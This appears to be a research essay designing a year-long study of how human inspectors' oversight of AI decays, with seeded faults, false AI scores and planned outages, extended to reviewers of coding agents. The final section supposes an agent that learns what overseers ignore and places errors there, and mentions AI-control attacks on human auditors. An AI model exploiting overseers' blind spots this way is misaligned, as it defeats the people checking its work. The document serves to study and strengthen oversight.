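Drug makers already have some of what they would need to measure oversight. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), an industry guide to checking injectable medicines, recommends that inspectors requalify at least once a year on a kit of good and defective containers. In a typical kit, about 10% are defective. The guide also suggests limiting how many good containers an inspector may reject, for example to 5–10%, so the test measures false alarms as well as detected defects. A plant could run this test monthly instead of yearly,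 with inspectors working both with and without an AI.

### What a factory can't show

Inspection is a narrow task. A factory study could show how attention, reliance and visual skill change over a year, but it would provide much less evidence about how well people judge an AI agent's plans. Inspection AI also doesn't adapt to its overseer, which makes changes in the inspector easier to measure. But a good result wouldn't show that people can oversee a machine that hides its errors.

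Inspectors who know about the study may try harder, at least for the first few weeks. Finding enough inspectors is also a problem. Senoner and colleagues recruited all 56 available workers on one Siemens shift, so a larger study would probably need several shifts or plants.

A firm may also refuse to publish the results, because a finding that its inspectors miss 40% of faults would prompt questions from customers and lawyers. If only the firms with good results publish, oversight will look more durable than it is. Researchers can reduce this risk by registering the study publicly and agreeing on publication with the firm before they place the first fault, perhaps in return for keeping the firm anonymous. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun tested a company's employees with fake phishing emails. They published an embarrassing result about the company's training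 without naming the company.

### Twelve lines over twelve months

Suppose a manufacturer has 12 production lines with ten inspectors each. The inspectors look at a photograph of every part, and once their line has the AI, they also see the AI's quality score for the part. Each inspects about 40,000 parts a month, which takes just under three hours a day at five seconds per part. One part in 1,000 is faulty.

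Gan and Gan propose a stepped-wedge design, in which teams receive the AI in random order. Here, three lines could receive it at a time.

| Lines | AI arrives at the start of | Months of use by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| First three | Month 3 | 10 |
| Next three | Month 6 | 7 |
| Next three | Month 9 | 4 |
| Last three | Month 12 | 1 |

In month 8, three of the 12 lines have used the AI for six months, three for three months, and six have never used it. If detection falls on all the lines at once, the cause is probably something they share, such as a new product or a hot summer. If it falls on each line some months after the AI arrives, the AI is a much more likely cause. The lines get the AI in random order so that managers can't give it first to the line with the most problems. Inspectors should stay on their own line, because someone who moves between lines could carry habits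 from one to another.

Every month, researchers would give each inspector an announced exam of 200 stored photographs to check without the AI. Inspectors whose line has the AI would also check another 200 with it. About 10% of the exam photographs would show a fault. The researchers would also mix a few stored photographs of faulty parts into normal work, without telling anyone which ones they are.

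| Monthly measure | How researchers take it | What a decline would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Detection with the AI | Seeded faults in normal work, with the AI's own score | Weaker protection, whatever the cause |
| Detection without the AI | The unaided half of the exam | Lost skill |
| Response to a wrong verdict | Seeded faults in normal work, with a false passing score | Automation bias |
| Response to a silent failure | Ten seeded faults of one type over a week, all with passing scores | Complacency |
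| Recovery after an outage | No AI for three days on a few lines | Out-of-the-loop problem, or lost skill if recovery is slow |

Unlike a wrong verdict, a silent failure is a pattern of mistakes, so researchers count how many of the ten faults the inspector passes before telling anyone that the AI seems to be missing something. Each inspector should face this test only once, in a random month after the AI arrives, because Manzey's group found that one missed fault can change how people respond to the next. That leaves about three inspectors to test each month on the first three lines, so this measure could reveal only large changes.

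For the outage, the researchers turn off the AI for three days each month on one line in each three-line group that has it. Everyone knows it is off. The researchers record how many days the line takes to return to its detection rate from before the AI arrived, because a single average over the three days would hide how quickly it recovered. A quick recovery would suggest that the inspectors were out of practice or had stopped following the work closely, while a slow one would suggest that they had lost skill.

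### Telling the causes apart

No measure isolates a process perfectly, so comparisons between measures matter most. If inspectors still catch a type of fault in the unaided exam but pass it at work when the AI gives it a high score, they haven't lost the skill. The time they spent on the photograph can then help separate complacency from automation bias. Someone who passed it in half a second hardly looked, while someone who studied it for five seconds may have seen the fault and deferred to the AI.

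If exam results hold steady while detection in normal work falls, the likely problem is attention, which an exam alone could easily miss. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), which reports the mammography test mentioned earlier, gives an example. Of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in normal work, seven were found by all six radiologists in the later test session.

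Drug inspection has a related dispute over whether an exam can measure fatigue. Shabushnig (2022) lists common findings by US regulators, including that test conditions must match routine inspection and that plants must address fatigue. ECA Academy's *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)* also recommends taking fatigue into account. Posset and colleagues doubt that an exam can measure it, because people whose jobs depend on the result are nervous, and adrenaline counteracts their tiredness. They also argue that proper breaks should prevent fatigue, but that claim needs a direct test, such as hiding faults in normal work.

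The exam has far more faults than normal work, so researchers shouldn't compare the two hit rates directly, but they can compare each with its own earlier results. Within the exam, where the fault rate is the same with and without the AI, they can also use Gan and Gan's method for measuring how much the AI helps.

This method requires three scores on comparable photographs: the inspectors alone, the inspectors with the AI, and the AI alone. In Gan and Gan's model, independent evidence adds up in the square of sensitivity, so people who use the AI perfectly should achieve

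$$d'^2_{\text{together}} = d'^2_{\text{person}} + d'^2_{\text{AI}}$$

Suppose inspectors alone catch 80% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of good parts, which gives a squared sensitivity of 6.2. The AI alone catches 93% and wrongly flags 2%, which gives 12.5. Together they should reach 18.7, enough to catch about 99% of faults while wrongly flagging 2% of good parts. If they catch only 95% and still wrongly flag 2%, their squared sensitivity is 13.7, so the AI has added 7.5 to the inspectors' score, out of a possible 12.5.

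The gap could mean inspectors defer to the AI, or that they and the AI miss the same faults. The wrong-verdict test helps distinguish between these explanations. The model also assumes the AI shows a graded score, so at a station that shows only "pass" or "fail", some of the gap would come from the missing detail.

Testing the AI alone every month also shows whether it has got worse, for instance because a supplier has changed a component. If it has, detection will fall even if the inspectors haven't changed. The same test would reveal a real silent failure.

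Gan and Gan's method can also estimate how much skill people lose from month to month. Let $y_t$ be an inspector's unaided squared sensitivity in month $t$, minus that of an untrained person. Then

$$y_{t+1} = q\,y_t + u_t$$

where $q$ is the share of skill that survives the month and $u_t$ is what practice and training add. If someone gets no practice and falls from 6.0 to 5.4, $q$ is 0.9. Luck can make forgetting look worse than it is, because an inspector with an unusually good score in March will probably score lower in April. Researchers can correct for this by scoring two halves of each exam separately, since good luck in one half says nothing about luck in the other.

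Gan and Gan suggest giving extra training to a randomly chosen group of people to test whether lost practice causes the decline. If unaided detection stays the same among those who don't get the training, people may not lose this skill very quickly, and its loss is less of a concern for the plant.

### How many faults the study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in the hit rate from 90% to 80%. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and want an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. If each seeded fault is an independent trial, the number needed in each period is

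$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{(0.9 - 0.8)^2} \approx 200$$

At a natural rate of one fault in 1,000 parts, inspectors would have to check about 200,000 parts to see 200 faults. A large plant may well inspect that many in a month. But to find the faults that inspectors missed, someone would have to examine all 200,000 again, more carefully than the first time. Even at five seconds each, that would take 278 hours. Seeding faults avoids this second inspection because researchers already know which parts they seeded.

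Repeated tests of the same workers raise the number, because ten results from one tired inspector say less about the group than one result from each of ten inspectors. If each inspector sees $m$ seeded faults and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's results are, a standard correction multiplies the sample by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If each inspector gets ten faults and $\rho$ is 0.05, the required number of faults rises by a factor of 1.45, from 200 to about 290. The 30 inspectors on three lines would provide 300. Comparing inspectors with their own earlier scores would recover only some of the lost precision, because people decline at different rates. Inspectors on the same line also share a supervisor and lighting, so adding faults can't fully make up for having only 12 lines.

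Measuring sensitivity also requires many good items. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 good items measures an illustrative $d'$ of 1.6 with a standard error of about 0.25. Using 400 good items reduces the error to 0.16. The extra good items help because false alarms are rare, so their rate is hard to estimate from a small sample.

Comparing five measures every month for a year would give 60 results, and about three would look significant by chance alone. The researchers should therefore name one main comparison in advance, such as unaided detection six months after the AI arrives.

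### When the test changes the inspector

Seeding faults makes them less rare, which counters the low-prevalence effect and may restore the attention that researchers are trying to measure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) found that inserting test cases into simulated breast screening changed people's criterion, but found no convincing gain in sensitivity.

Researchers can limit the problem by spreading the seeded faults out over time. Ten seeded faults among 40,000 parts raise the fault rate from 0.10% to about 0.13%. If the researchers put all ten into one day's 2,000 parts, the rate that day would be 0.6%. Evans and colleagues added cases to normal screening, which raised the cancer rate from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case.

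False AI scores are harder to hide. If the AI catches 93% of faults, it misses about three of the 40 that an inspector naturally encounters in a month. Planting ten more misses would more than quadruple that number, and the inspector might reasonably stop trusting the AI. Planting three would only double it, but three lines would then provide just 90 results a month, enough to detect a fall from 90% to about 73%. The study has to give up some precision because planting more misses could remove the complacency it is meant to measure.

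Long studies of phishing suggest that repeated testing can make people either less or more likely to fall for an attack. Tóth, Dubniczky and Limonova (*Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, 2025) spent a year training over 1,300 employees and sending them simulated phishing emails. Successful attacks halved within six months. But Lain and colleagues sent eight such emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months, and randomly chose half to see a training page if they fell for one. This half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, and the other half took 2,155.

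People may also get better at the test. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts without AI were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, when the pool had more practice. An improvement like this could hide a loss of skill. The lines that don't have the AI yet help correct for it, since their inspectors take the same unaided exams.

The researchers should use new photographs each month and give no immediate feedback on seeded faults. They could also add two inspectors per line and test them only at the start and end of the year. If the inspectors tested every month do better than the added inspectors in month 12, the monthly tests have probably kept them alert. With ten faults each, the 24 added inspectors would be enough to show a difference of about ten percentage points.

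### Protecting workers and customers

Inspectors can consent to hidden tests without knowing when the tests will happen. Evans and colleagues had written consent from all 14 radiologists. The employees in Lain and colleagues' study knew their company sometimes sent fake phishing emails, but they didn't individually consent and received no general debriefing. A factory should get each inspector's written consent. Someone other than a manager should ask for it, inspectors should be able to refuse without their supervisor finding out, and the researchers should explain the hidden tests at the end.

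The firm should not use the scores to discipline anyone. Airports may have good reason to make low-scoring screeners retrain, but in this study a penalty like that would make people anxious about the test and give them a reason to look for the planted photographs.

The individual scores would also be too unreliable. An inspector whose hit rate falls from 90% to 80%, with false alarms at 5%, loses 0.44 in sensitivity. With 20 faulty and 180 good photographs in each exam, the standard error of that change is about 0.55, so many inspectors who hadn't declined would appear to have.

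Outside researchers should keep the individual scores and give managers only averages for whole lines. Lain and colleagues received anonymised data, and the company assured them that it wouldn't use the data to assess employees' performance. The firm and the researchers should also agree in advance on what to do if a line's detection rate falls dangerously low. For example, the plant could add a second inspection on that line without seeing anyone's individual score.

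If the seeded faults are physical parts, the plant has to recover every one. This study would use more than 17,000 seeded faults in a year, so a plant that failed to recover one in 1,000 would lose track of about 17 faulty parts. Photographs avoid this problem, as long as the system keeps decisions about them separate from decisions about real parts. Where inspectors have to handle the product, each seeded item needs a serial number, and the plant should hold the batch until it has accounted for every seeded item.

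The AI should also keep checking real parts during the wrong-verdict and silent-failure tests, and only stored photographs should get false scores. During the planned outages, the AI could still run in the background and hold back suspicious parts without showing the inspectors. Even harmless tests can cause trouble. Lain and colleagues' partner company cancelled one fake email, which imitated fraud by a chief executive, because it confused staff.

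### Running the study on people who supervise AI agents

The same five measures would work for coding agents, but each result would take much more reviewing time. An inspector can look at 200 photographs in 17 minutes. If a programmer needs half an hour to review an agent's work, 200 reviews take 100 hours. A study would need more people, longer periods or a less ambitious target, such as detecting only a larger fall, from 90% to 70%, which takes about 60 faults per period.

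Researchers would also need a way to establish which work is correct. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation, so a company may have only human judgement to check against, which is what it wants to test. Gan and Gan suggest planting errors in work that experts have already verified. In AI research, these errors could include a reversed sign or a model tested on its own training data. The results would cover only the types of error that researchers planted.

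Anthropic's approval experiment shows how to test oversight safely, because its dangerous commands were only text. Its testers also didn't know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. In tests of how people review finished code, the planted errors should stay in a copy of the project that nobody can release.

The unaided test may be the hardest to run. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid developers to do some tasks with AI and others without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned without it. A year-long study could lose the people who rely on agents most, whose skill is most in doubt. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. A monthly exam of an hour or two could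 use both ideas.

Working time is also harder to measure, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. METR found that this made developers' self-reported times unreliable. Researchers who want to measure recovery after an outage should therefore track whether people catch deliberately planted errors, rather than how long they say they worked.

Agents may change several times during the year. Researchers could use saved work from one version of an agent for the exam, so that changes in the scores come from the overseers. This would keep the scores comparable, but the exam would gradually become less like the overseers' daily work. Researchers would also have to test each new version without overseers, since a better agent leaves different errors for them to catch.

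Fixed seeded errors also can't show how people cope with an agent that learns what they ignore. To test that, a separate team could study the overseers' habits and place errors in the files they rarely open, or in the first hours of an outage. Researchers in AI control, who study how to use AI systems safely even if those systems try to cause harm, already create attacks to test their safeguards. Some of these safeguards send suspicious work to human auditors, on the assumption that an audit always reveals an attack. Gan and Gan propose using the attacks to test the auditors repeatedly, because such a safeguard can weaken even if the software and the number of audits stay the same.
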